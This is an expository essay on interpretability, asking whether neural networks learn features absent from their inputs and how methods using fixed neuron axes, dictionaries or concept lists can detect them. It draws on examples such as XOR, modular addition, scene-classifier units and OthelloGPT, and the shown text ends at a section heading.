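# Detecting New Features in Deep Networks with Fixed Coordinate Systems

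## Features, coordinates and what it means for a feature to be new

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the outputs are right. In the process, the inner layers learn to respond to properties of the input that no one specified, which researchers call features. Much of the work in interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings, is finding these features.

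Most methods for finding features examine the network in what is, in a broad sense, a fixed coordinate system: its individual neurons, a list of directions, or a list of named concepts. But training produces features nobody put in, and a coordinate system chosen before the search may not include them. How serious this is depends on what a feature is and on which part of the coordinate system stays fixed.

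### Activations, directions and readouts

For each input, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called its activation. The list can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. Each neuron, or hidden unit, supplies one coordinate. The geometry is the same whether a layer has two neurons, which give points in a plane, or belongs to a large language model and gives points in a space of thousands of dimensions.

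Suppose one input produces the activation *p* = (2, 1) and another produces *q* = (1.2, 1.6). From *p* to *q*, the first neuron's value falls by 0.8 and the second's rises by 0.6, so by Pythagoras the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the points is 1. A direction is a vector of length one, such as *u* = (0.6, 0.8). Projecting an activation onto *u* means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. For *p* this gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and for *q* it gives 0.72 + 1.28 = 2. If the network stored a feature along *u*, the feature's value would be the same for both inputs, but someone watching the neurons separately would record two changes.

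A linear readout is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *b*. Projection is the special case in which the weights form a unit vector and the constant is zero. Adding a threshold (the answer is yes if the sum is at least zero) divides the plane in two along a straight line. Each neuron in the next layer also takes a weighted sum of the current layer and then applies a simple nonlinear function, so a feature that a linear readout can recover is available to the rest of the network in one step.

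The meaning of "feature" is less settled than the geometry. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions, elements of a learned dictionary, and components of a circuit as possible meanings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. These uses share the idea of a property of the input that the network computes and represents in its activations, which is what "feature" means from here on.

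### The exclusive-or problem

The exclusive-or function is the smallest case in which a network needs a feature that its inputs lack. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one is 1. A linear readout *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* can compute it only if four inequalities hold at once.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Exclusive-or | Condition on the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | *b* < 0 |
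| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ + *b* ≥ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ + *b* ≥ 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≥ 0, or *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≥ −*b*. The top row makes −*b* positive, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* must be positive, but the bottom row requires it to be negative, so no choice of weights works. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course, adds a geometric proof. The segment joining the two points with answer 0 crosses the segment joining the two points with answer 1 at (0.5, 0.5), so no straight line can separate the segments. Of the sixteen yes-or-no functions of two binary inputs, a linear readout can compute all except exclusive-or and its negation.

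The inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ fully determine the answer, but they don't include a suitable coordinate. Two hidden units can supply one. Let *h*₁ be 1 when *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 0.5 (at least one input is on), and let *h*₂ be 1 when *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at most 1.5 (the inputs are not both on).

| (*x*₁, *x*₂) | (*h*₁, *h*₂) | *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
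| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |

In the new coordinates, a plain weighted sum equals the exclusive-or. This requires the thresholds, because without them *h*₁ and *h*₂ would be weighted sums of the inputs, and any weighted sum of them would be too, so it could not equal the exclusive-or. The new coordinates also change distances. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) were √2 apart, as far as any two corners of the square, and now map to the same point.

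One hidden unit is enough to compute exclusive-or if the output unit also receives the inputs directly. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, gave a hidden unit a threshold of 1.5, so that it comes on only when both inputs are on, and connected it to the output with a weight of −2. The output unit, with a threshold of 0.5, then receives *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*h*, which equals the exclusive-or of the inputs. The hidden unit acts as a third input to the output unit, and if that value had been supplied with the other two inputs, the problem would have needed no hidden unit.

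They also had a network of this shape learn its weights by training. It solved the task after 558 sweeps through the four patterns, but its hidden unit came on when neither input was on. The task can therefore be solved with at least three sets of new features ("at least one" with "not both", "both", and "neither"), and an observer who knows only the task cannot tell which set a particular network has acquired.

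In this example, exclusive-or is nonlinear in the input *x* but linear in the layer's activations *h*. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) similarly describes features as often highly nonlinear patterns in the input, which a layer may still encode along straight directions in its activation space.

### Backpropagation and "useful new features"

Engineers could build hidden features by hand well before 1986. The perceptron, an early trainable network associated with Frank Rosenblatt, had "feature analysers" between input and output, but its designers set the connections into these analysers, so the network learned only the final step. There was a guaranteed learning rule for networks without hidden units, but no equally powerful rule for networks with them, because a training example specifies the desired output but not what a hidden unit should do.

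*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) addressed this with a procedure that became the standard way to train networks. A forward pass computes the output *y* for each example. The error is half the sum of squared differences between outputs and targets, *E* = ½ Σ(*y* − *d*)². A backward pass then applies the chain rule, layer by layer from the output down, to calculate how a small change in each weight would change *E*. Every weight moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error, Δ*w* = −ε ∂*E*/∂*w*, and the cycle repeats. Hidden units have no targets of their own, so they come to respond to whatever lowers the error at the output. The paper claimed that this "ability to create useful new features" set backpropagation apart from the perceptron procedure.

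In one of two supporting demonstrations, a network with six binary inputs had to detect whether a pattern was symmetrical about its centre. No single input gives any evidence of this. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 patterns, the network could do it with two hidden units. Inputs at mirror-image positions had weights equal in size and opposite in sign, so their contributions cancelled to zero when the pattern was symmetrical. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other pattern did this. In their longer account, Rumelhart and colleagues admitted that the solution was more elegant than any they had considered.

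The other demonstration used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. The network learned facts such as who Colin's aunt is. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so every pair of people was equally far apart in the input. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network got the other four right. In a layer of six units, one distinguished English from Italian people, another encoded generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. Most of the six ignored nationality, which placed each English person close to their Italian counterpart. None of this structure was explicit in the input or output codes.

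This is strong evidence that training can create features, but more limited evidence about how to find them. Rumelhart and colleagues read the features off the weights of six units by eye, after shrinking the weights slightly at every training step to make them easier to interpret. The network was small enough to print on a page, and its neurons happened to be a good coordinate system.

### Emergent features and sudden abilities

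This report takes its sense of "new" from the philosopher Tim Räz. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) calls a concept emergent when it is learned, is not hardwired into the model, and does not correspond to one of the labelled classes. His example is a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars, in which researchers found a neuron that picks out aeroplanes. Räz treats a concept as an ability that requires neither consciousness nor a mental state, so his definition also applies to features if we exclude input coordinates, since a network that merely copies one to a later layer has acquired nothing. An emergent feature is therefore one that the network learned and that was not built in or given as an input coordinate or a training label. In the exclusive-or network, the "neither input on" unit meets this definition, but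 the exclusive-or value does not because it was the label.

Much of the literature on language models uses "emergence" in a different sense, to mean an ability that is absent in small models and appears abruptly in large ones. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Such a jump may reflect only how the test is scored. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the simplest case, in which an underlying score grows smoothly with the logarithm of scale but the benchmark records only whether it has passed a threshold. The reported ability then jumps from 0 to 1 although nothing inside the model has changed abruptly.

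A new feature and a sudden ability can each occur without the other. Krakauer and colleagues cite OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board without any scaling. When both occur, they may occur at different times. Zhao notes that in networks that learn modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), the parts of the mechanism are already traceable before accuracy on unseen problems jumps.

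Krakauer and colleagues define emergence more narrowly than Räz does. They require a compressed internal description that predicts behaviour without reference to the details beneath it, and they doubt that a property is emergent if extensive training has in effect programmed it in. A single exclusive-or unit would probably fail that standard. Räz's weaker definition is the useful one for detection, since a feature can go unnoticed whether or not it compresses anything.

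### Five things that can stay fixed

The most obvious candidates for a fixed coordinate system are the input coordinates, such as pixel values, the codes for words, or *x*₁ and *x*₂. Whoever prepares the data chooses them before training starts. The exclusive-or proof applies only to these coordinates. It shows that a linear readout of the input misses the feature, even though a linear readout of the same network's hidden layer can recover it.

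The architecture fixes the neuron axes. Training changes what a neuron responds to but not its axis, so a new feature can appear on an old axis, as the family-tree features did. Whether to expect this depends on the layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a nonlinear function applied neuron by neuron makes the axes special, and they call such axes a privileged basis. In a layer without such a function, one could multiply every activation by an invertible matrix *M* and build *M*⁻¹ into the weights that follow. The network would behave identically but have different coordinates, so there is no reason to expect a feature to line up with any of them.

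Researchers can also fit a frame to the network. One such frame is a dictionary, a list of directions, called atoms, chosen so that adding up a few of them approximately rebuilds each activation. Researchers usually find a dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, on the large network's activations. The dictionary is adapted to what the network had learned at the time of fitting and stays fixed afterwards. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that dictionary features do not give a unique decomposition of the network's activity.

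All of these depend on the space itself, which stays fixed. A layer with *d* neurons produces *d* numbers both before and after training, and straight-line distance is measured the same way throughout. This alone is a mild restriction, because training can still rearrange points within the space. A method that looks only for single directions adds a stronger restriction. If a feature's values form a circle, like the hours on a clock face, no projection onto one direction keeps them all distinct and in their proper order. Two coordinates are enough to do this, and the dimension of the space need not change.

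The last kind of frame, which is not geometric, is a list of human concepts against which a method compares whatever it finds. The search that found the aeroplane neuron used such a list, so it could not have reported a concept missing from it. This limitation is central to Räz's criticism of such methods. Because the search fixed both the neuron axes and the list, its results could not have shown which of the two was responsible for a failure.

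### Representing a feature and detecting it

A network represents a feature, and an observer uses a method to detect it. Part of the confusion between the two comes from the word "feature", which can mean either the internal state that carries information or the information itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls these the vehicle sense and the content sense, and argues that keeping them apart lets researchers ask separate questions about each. A method may be designed to detect the right content but test for the wrong vehicle.

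The opposite error is to find a feature that no unit in the network computes. In the trained exclusive-or network whose hidden unit signals "neither input on", let *n* be 1 when that unit is on and 0 when it is off. Then *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *n* − 1 equals 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so a linear readout of the inputs and the hidden unit recovers "both inputs on" perfectly, although no unit computes it. Successful prediction shows that information is available at some point in the network. To show that the network relies on it, a researcher has to alter the activation and check that the output changes as expected. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore includes causal relevance in its definition, but cautions that even a causally relevant structure may be one of several the network has for the same concept.

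### Superposition and three views of features

The choice of frame became contentious because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. A layer of *d* neurons can have only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly so, and it can represent extra features along these slightly overlapping directions. Because of the overlap, each active feature makes others look slightly active. This interference is small when features are sparse, meaning that few occur in any one input. When Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions, it represented only the two most important if all five were usually present, and more of them when they were rare. Under superposition a single neuron responds to several unrelated features, so examining neurons one at a time gives a confusing picture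 of a network that may be well organized.

Researchers disagree about where to look for new features. Some hold that the network's own neurons are still the right coordinates, at least where the architecture makes those axes special. On this view, a new feature shows up as a change in what some neuron responds to. Others treat features as a fixed set of directions, usually more numerous than the neurons, so a new feature is a direction that an old dictionary may lack. A third group argues that many features are curves or surfaces in activation space, the "concept manifolds" in the title of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). If this is right, adding atoms to a dictionary might cover such a feature piece by piece without showing that the pieces belong together.

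## Evidence that networks learn features absent from their inputs

Debating where to look for new features makes sense only if training produces them often enough to matter. The 1986 networks showed that a few hidden units could learn new features. Later evidence comes from theorems about what a network gains by adjusting its own features, and from experiments on larger networks. These experiments vary considerably in how well they show that a network relies on the feature researchers found in it.

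### The cost of fixed features

Suppose we want to approximate a function *f* of *d* input numbers by a weighted sum of *n* simpler functions. One way is to choose the *n* functions in advance, such as polynomials or waves, and adjust only their weights in the sum. A network with one hidden layer computes

*f*ₙ(*x*) = *c*₀ + Σ *c*ₖ φ(*a*ₖ·*x* + *b*ₖ),

where φ is an S-shaped function. Here training can adjust the weights *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ inside each unit as well as the outer weights *c*ₖ, so the functions in the sum can change to suit the target. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, compared the two methods.

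Barron measured the difficulty of a target *f* by *C* = ∫ |ω| |*f̂*(ω)| dω, where *f̂*(ω) is the amplitude of the wave of frequency ω in *f*. Functions that oscillate rapidly have a large *C*. If *C* is finite, for every *n* there is a network of *n* units whose average squared error on a ball of radius *r* is at most (2*rC*)²/*n*. For any *n* functions fixed in advance, some target in the same class has a squared error of at least order *n*^(−2/*d*), where *d* is the input dimension.

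For *d* = 10 and a target error of 0.01, ignoring constants, setting 1/*n* = 0.01 gives *n* = 100 learned units, while setting *n*^(−0.2) = 0.01 gives *n* = 100⁵, or ten billion, fixed functions. The network with 100 units has (*d* + 2)*n* + 1 = 1,201 adjustable parameters.

The fixed functions do so badly because a high-dimensional space has too many different slow waves. Barron's proof uses cosine waves whose frequency vectors have non-negative whole-number entries. If the entries may add up to at most 2, there are 3 such waves in one dimension and 66 in ten. As functions, these waves are at right angles to one another. If 2*n* of them are scaled to length one and projected onto the space that the *n* fixed functions span, the squared lengths of the projections add up to at most *n*. They therefore average at most one half, so at least one wave has half or more of its squared length outside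 that space. An adjustable unit avoids the problem because it has to match only the waves in the target. For the upper bound, Barron treated the target as an average over infinitely many possible units. A random sample of *n* units approximates this average with a squared error that falls as 1/*n*.

Barron pointed out that the constant *C* can grow exponentially with *d*, in which case the network also needs exponentially many units (though the fixed functions do even worse). He also noted that the theorem guarantees only that good weights exist, not that training will find them, and he knew of no algorithm that provably finds them in a reasonable time. The theorem also concerns functions that stay fixed while the network learns its task, not a frame that an observer fits to the finished network.

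### Training that leaves features alone

A network whose features can change may still learn without changing them much. If every weight θᵢ stays close to its starting value θᵢ⁰, the output is approximately

*f*(*x*; θ) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ⁰) + Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰) ∂*f*(*x*; θ⁰)/∂θᵢ.

The random starting weights fix the derivatives on the right, which are functions of the input. Training changes only their coefficients. The network then behaves like a method with one fixed function per weight, so Barron's lower bound applies with *n* equal to the number of weights.

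Researchers call this the kernel regime, or lazy training. The kernel is the table of similarities between inputs, which governs this kind of training and stays constant throughout. Theorists like this regime because its mathematics is nearly that of ordinary linear regression, and very wide networks can approach it under suitable scaling. But Zhao cautions that a theorem about lazy training may explain why a wide network converges without explaining how any network learns features. In the feature-learning regime, or rich regime, the hidden units change what they respond to during training.

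A network can pass from the first regime to the second within one training run. Some researchers use this shift to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it gets unseen ones right. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) give a typical case in *Are UFOs Real?*, where a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) learned division modulo 97. It passed 99% accuracy on the training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 steps to do so on unseen examples. Accuracy on unseen examples stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps in between.

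### Circles in modular addition

The best-understood new features come from modular addition, in which a network receives two whole numbers *x* and *y* and must output the remainder when *x* + *y* is divided by *p*. Each number usually has its own input unit, so the input encoding places 3 no closer to 4 than to 10.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that small transformers learn for this task. The networks place the numbers on circles. For a frequency ω = 2π*k*/*p*, with *k* a whole number, *x* becomes the point (cos ω*x*, sin ω*x*), and adding *y* means rotating that point by the angle ω*y*. The network can compute the rotated point from products of the separate coordinates:

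cos ω(*x* + *y*) = cos ω*x* cos ω*y* − sin ω*x* sin ω*y*

sin ω(*x* + *y*) = sin ω*x* cos ω*y* + cos ω*x* sin ω*y*

To score a candidate answer *z*, the network computes cos ω(*x* + *y* − *z*), again from products of sines and cosines. The score is highest, at 1, when *z* equals *x* + *y* modulo *p*, since *p* steps bring the point back to its start. With a single frequency, the second-best answer can score almost as high. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap, because only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency.

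The evidence that the network uses these circles is unusually good. Nanda and colleagues found the sines and cosines in both the weights and the activations, and trigonometric identities explain how the network computes each layer from the one before. They also removed individual Fourier components (the parts at particular frequencies) and checked the effect on performance. Predicting cos ω*x* from an activation would have been much weaker evidence, since this might be possible with any layer that keeps all the numbers distinct.

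Nanda and colleagues also traced how the feature developed, dividing training into memorization, formation of the circular mechanism, and a cleanup in which the memorizing components disappear. A later account, reviewed in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explains this sequence by weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training and so favours whichever mechanism gets the same result with smaller weights. Researchers then confirmed a prediction based on that account, that a network could also "ungrok", losing its general solution when training continued on too little data.

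These studies did not explain why training produces waves at all, or how the imperfect signals of many neurons combine. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) answered both questions in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, for a network simple enough to analyse fully. It has one hidden layer of 512 neurons and learns addition modulo 23. After training, the weight from input number *j* into a given neuron is α cos(ω*j* + φ), and the weight from that neuron to output number *j* is β cos(ω*j* + 2φ). Each neuron has one frequency, and together the neurons cover all eleven frequencies possible with this modulus.

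The doubled phase, 2φ, has a simple explanation if the neuron squares its input, as in most of the theory of He and colleagues. For inputs *x* and *y*, the neuron receives

α cos(ω*x* + φ) + α cos(ω*y* + φ) = 2α cos(ω(*x* − *y*)/2) cos(ω(*x* + *y*)/2 + φ),

and squaring this gives

2α² cos²(ω(*x* − *y*)/2) [1 + cos(ω(*x* + *y*) + 2φ)].

A wave in *x* + *y* with phase 2φ has appeared. Multiplying it by an output weight with the same phase produces cos ω(*x* + *y* − *z*), the score for candidate *z*, plus unwanted terms that depend on φ. The neurons that share a frequency have phases spread almost evenly around the circle, so the unwanted terms cancel when the output layer adds up the neurons' contributions.

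One flaw survives the cancellation, which is the factor cos²(ω(*x* − *y*)/2) in front. It creates false peaks at 2*x* and 2*y*. Summing over all eleven frequencies, for *x* and *y* that differ, gives these scores up to a common scale:

| Candidate answer, modulo 23 | Score |
|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 5.25 |
| 2*x* or 2*y* | 2.375 |
| any other number | −0.5 |

The right answer always wins, though the network has a systematic second choice that nobody would have designed.

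A neuron's random starting weights are a mixture of all frequencies. He and colleagues proved that a frequency which starts out strong, and whose input and output phases are already nearly aligned, grows exponentially faster than the rest until it is the only one left. The random starting weights therefore determine which wave each neuron acquires. In the kernel regime, the neurons would have kept their original mixtures. To simplify the problem, the proof assumes small starting weights and mostly replaces the usual activation function with squaring. The main experiments train on every possible pair of numbers, so they have no unseen pairs on which to test generalization. However, the single-frequency pattern also appeared in networks with an ordinary activation function.

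### Aeroplane detectors in scene classifiers

Photographs lack the exact structure that a mathematician can recognize in modular addition, and the evidence from image networks has a longer and more disputed history. From 2015 onwards, researchers reported single neurons in these networks that appeared to detect objects the training data didn't label. The fullest account is *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020).

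One study examined a network trained on 1.8 million photographs to sort scenes into 365 categories, such as airfield, hangar and ski resort. For each unit in a layer, the researchers marked the regions of an image where the unit's activation was in its top 1%. A separate segmentation program marked the regions that contained each of 1,825 visual concepts. The researchers scored each unit against each concept by dividing the area where the two markings overlapped by the total area that either covered, and labelled the unit with its best-scoring concept if the score reached 4%. In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units, they found units that matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

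Unit 150, the aeroplane neuron in Räz's example, had an overlap of 9.0%. The scene labels were only an indirect guide to whether a photograph contained an aeroplane, since photographs of airfields and hangars do not always include one. Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet, a different collection of photographs in which aeroplanes are labelled. A single threshold on the unit's peak activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, weighting the two groups equally.

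To find out whether the network used such units, they set some of them to zero without retraining. The four units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all 365 categories fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept the top twenty and removed the 492 least important units, ski-resort accuracy was still 77.7%. Other scene categories gave similar results. This is good evidence that a few units provide most of the information the network needs to recognize each scene, but the experiment did not test unit 150 by itself.

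Bau and colleagues found more direct evidence in networks that generate images. The input to such a network is a list of random numbers, which contains no objects, and the network is trained without labels. In a network that generated pictures of churches, switching off the twenty units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree area. The buildings stayed intact, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had stood. Switching on twenty door units added doors to buildings but almost never to the sky.

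*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) questions the term "object detector" by measuring how often such units are wrong. For one unit in an object classifier, 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were monarch butterflies. But the collection held 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold that passed only those 60 images missed 95% of them. At the threshold that best balanced hits against errors, more than 99% of the images that passed were not monarchs. The units that scored highest for buses, two of them in scene classifiers, were no more selective.

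The 99% figure is weaker evidence against the unit than it seems, because monarchs made up fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the images. Even if a detector caught every monarch and wrongly accepted only a tenth of the other images, about 98% of the images it accepted would not be monarchs. Weighting the two groups equally, as in the test of the aeroplane unit, removes this effect. The butterflies that the unit missed are harder to explain. Gale and colleagues concluded that these units respond to some unknown property that is more common in the named object than elsewhere. Räz similarly suggests that the network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane.

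This objection is to the label. A detector of shiny tubes would also be a feature that nobody supplied, so unit 150 remains a reasonable example of an emergent feature, even though what it detects is uncertain. How much any single unit matters is more doubtful. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that as many as 37 units matched "airplane" in another image network, ResNet, and predicts that removing all of them would do little harm to the network's ability to detect aeroplanes. That is a guess, but the ski-resort experiment doesn't rule it out, because it measured the recognition of scenes rather than objects.

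Later work studied directions rather than single units. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues extracted 10,000 directions from the penultimate layer of a ResNet trained on ImageNet, about five for every neuron. They then measured how early in the network a linear readout could recover each one. Some features, such as those for sky or grass, respond largely to colour and can be recovered almost from the start, so the network had little to construct. Others, including those for whiskers and insect legs, can be recovered only near the end. Many features related to people fall in between, although ImageNet has no dedicated class for humans.

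Fel and colleagues also compared this measure with how much each feature influenced the network's decisions. Complex features tended to have less influence, and important features became readable at earlier layers as training went on. Features that take many layers to build are the clearest examples of features absent from the input, but judged by their influence on decisions, they are often not what the network mainly relies on.

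### Board positions and evolutionary trees

The same question arises for sequence models, where the input is a string of symbols and the candidate feature is a situation the string does not state directly. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced OthelloGPT, the board-game model mentioned earlier. This transformer received only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules. Predicting a legal move requires knowing which squares are occupied and by whom, and each move can flip pieces far from the square played.

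Li and colleagues trained probes, small auxiliary networks, to predict the state of every square from the transformer's activations. Linear probes did poorly, but non-linear ones did well. A flexible enough probe might itself compute the board from a record of the moves, so they also changed the activations until the probe predicted a different position. The transformer's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, even when that position could not arise in a real game, which is evidence that the transformer uses the board state encoded in its activations.

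The need for a non-linear probe depended on how the pieces were labelled. The first probes classified each piece as black or white. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda showed that linear probes succeed if they classify it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that changing activations along the resulting directions also changes the predicted moves. The exclusive-or problem explains the difference. Let *m* be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move, and let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move. The piece is black when *m* and *t* are equal, which is the negation of exclusive-or. A layer can therefore store both *m* and *t* linearly while no linear readout of the two recovers the colour. The network's feature was linear, but the researchers' list of concepts divided the pieces by colour instead of by whether they belonged to the player about to move.

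In an example from biology, the structure behind the sequence is real and much larger. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA to predict each base from those before it. In *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), Michael Pearce and colleagues compared the model's activations for the genomes of many bacterial species. The activations lay near a curved surface. Although no single base in the input shows how closely species are related, species close together along the surface tended to be close on the evolutionary tree.

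The evidence that Evo 2 uses relatedness between species is weaker than the corresponding evidence for Othello. Related species share many simpler statistics, such as the proportions of the four bases, so a model that tracked only those would also place relatives near one another. Showing that Evo 2 relies on relatedness itself would require moving an activation along the surface and checking that the predicted DNA becomes more like that of the corresponding species. The shape of the surface is a separate question, best discussed with other curved features such as those for days of the week.

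### Correct outputs from disorderly features

In the cases so far, researchers found the structure they looked for. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) warn against expecting this in general. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, they argue that a network can give perfect outputs with features that are "fractured", where separate mechanisms do what one could do, and "entangled", where things that should vary independently affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

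Kumar and colleagues compared pairs of networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole image, and plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel produces an image for that neuron. The first network of each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues took a network that drew a skull, rewrote it in ordinary layers, and used gradient descent to train a second network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to reproduce the image.

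The two networks produce skulls that look identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden images are a patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. Varying one weight in the evolved network opened and closed the mouth, and varying another produced a wink. In the trained network, almost any change to a single weight distorted the picture and broke its symmetry.

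Kumar and colleagues found disorder not only along the trained network's neurons but also along axes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. They got the same result when they changed the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on any choice of axes. These results make it unlikely that the network's features would look orderly if the axes were simply rotated, but they do not rule out curved features or a larger dictionary of directions.

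The comparison does establish, as the exclusive-or networks did on a small scale, that a network's behaviour does not determine its internal features. A symmetrical picture does not prove that the network has a feature for symmetry. *Learning the identity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a much simpler task, in which networks only had to reproduce their input. In networks with several layers, each layer could have passed the input along unchanged, but training often produced layers that each altered it in ways that cancelled out overall.

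The trained network's hidden patterns were also absent from its inputs, and they combined to draw a skull, so the comparison does not show that it failed to learn new features. Nor does it show that gradient descent is at fault, because the evolved network had a different history. Its symmetry emerged long before anything resembling a skull, and people had chosen its ancestors partly for their promise. In earlier experiments that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same evolutionary algorithm produced bloated networks when it had to match a fixed target picture without human guidance. Learning one picture from three inputs also does little to favor a general rule.

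The evidence from large models is more indirect. Kumar and colleagues mention that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this error, which they acknowledge could reflect either a unified mechanism or better coverage by separate ones. Othello is more informative because researchers have examined the mechanism. Follow-up work found that the Othello transformer updates its representation of the board through many local rules, each specific to a move and an arrangement of nearby pieces. A disorderly computation can therefore still produce a feature that is easy to read and demonstrably in use.

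Two studies from November 2026 tested whether the disorder has consequences and whether training can reduce it. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, began with the function *y* = |*x*|. A hand-built network can use a single weight to set the slope on both sides of zero. They repeatedly trained such networks and ordinary ones towards a different slope and then back to the original, using only positive *x*. The hand-built networks kept their accuracy for negative *x* much better. Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage over trained copies. However, too large a change in slope damaged the hand-built networks as well.

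Sheppard and colleagues produced more orderly features using gradient descent. Alongside the main network they trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses and rebuilds the first one's activations, and they penalized the main network when its activations were hard to rebuild. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had hidden images that followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely. On division modulo 97, the best version of the method reached 99% accuracy on unseen examples in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. Unlike the judgement that the butterfly's features are better, the faster learning doesn't depend on visual inspection. It suggests that the disorder in the skull network comes more from how researchers usually train networks than from the limits of gradient descent.

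## The view that a network's own neurons are the right coordinates

Some of the features described so far, such as the aeroplane detector, lined up with single neurons, but the neurons of the trained skull network showed only a patchwork. The mathematics of the layer makes the neuron axes special, which gives researchers a reason to look for new features there. Whether those axes also carry readable features is an empirical question. For several years most of the field thought they did not, until three studies in October and November 2026 reopened the question.

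### Why a layer has special axes

A typical activation function acts on one neuron at a time, so its effect depends on how an activation lies relative to the neuron axes. In a layer of two neurons, for example, the common S-shaped function tanh turns the vector (1, 0) into (0.76, 0), which has length 0.76. The vector (0.71, 0.71) also has length 1, but tanh turns it into (0.61, 0.61), which has length 0.86. Because the function affects the two directions differently, placing a feature on an axis can help or hurt training.

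Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, tested whether this difference alone changes how a network arranges its features. The experiment compared ordinary tanh with a version that shrinks the length of the whole vector and leaves its direction alone:

*f*(*x*) = tanh(‖*x*‖) *x*/‖*x*‖

The two functions agree along the neuron axes and differ elsewhere. Rotating a vector before applying the second function gives the same result as rotating the output afterward. Ordinary tanh has this property only for transformations that reorder the axes or flip their signs. Bird tested each function in autoencoders with other sources of special directions removed. The activations formed discrete clusters arranged around the axes with ordinary tanh, but stayed continuous with the symmetric version.

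The tidy features that researchers find on neurons may therefore come partly from a design choice, as well as from the data. Bird's preliminary results also link the clustering to higher reconstruction error. Why a feature lies on an axis matters less to someone trying to find features, since it is easy to find there regardless of the cause.

Transformers have special axes in only some places. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token they keep a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every block reads from this stream through weighted sums and adds its result back. The neurons are inside blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. No such function acts on the stream's coordinates, so switching the stream to a different coordinate system and adjusting the weights to match would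 leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

### Outlier dimensions

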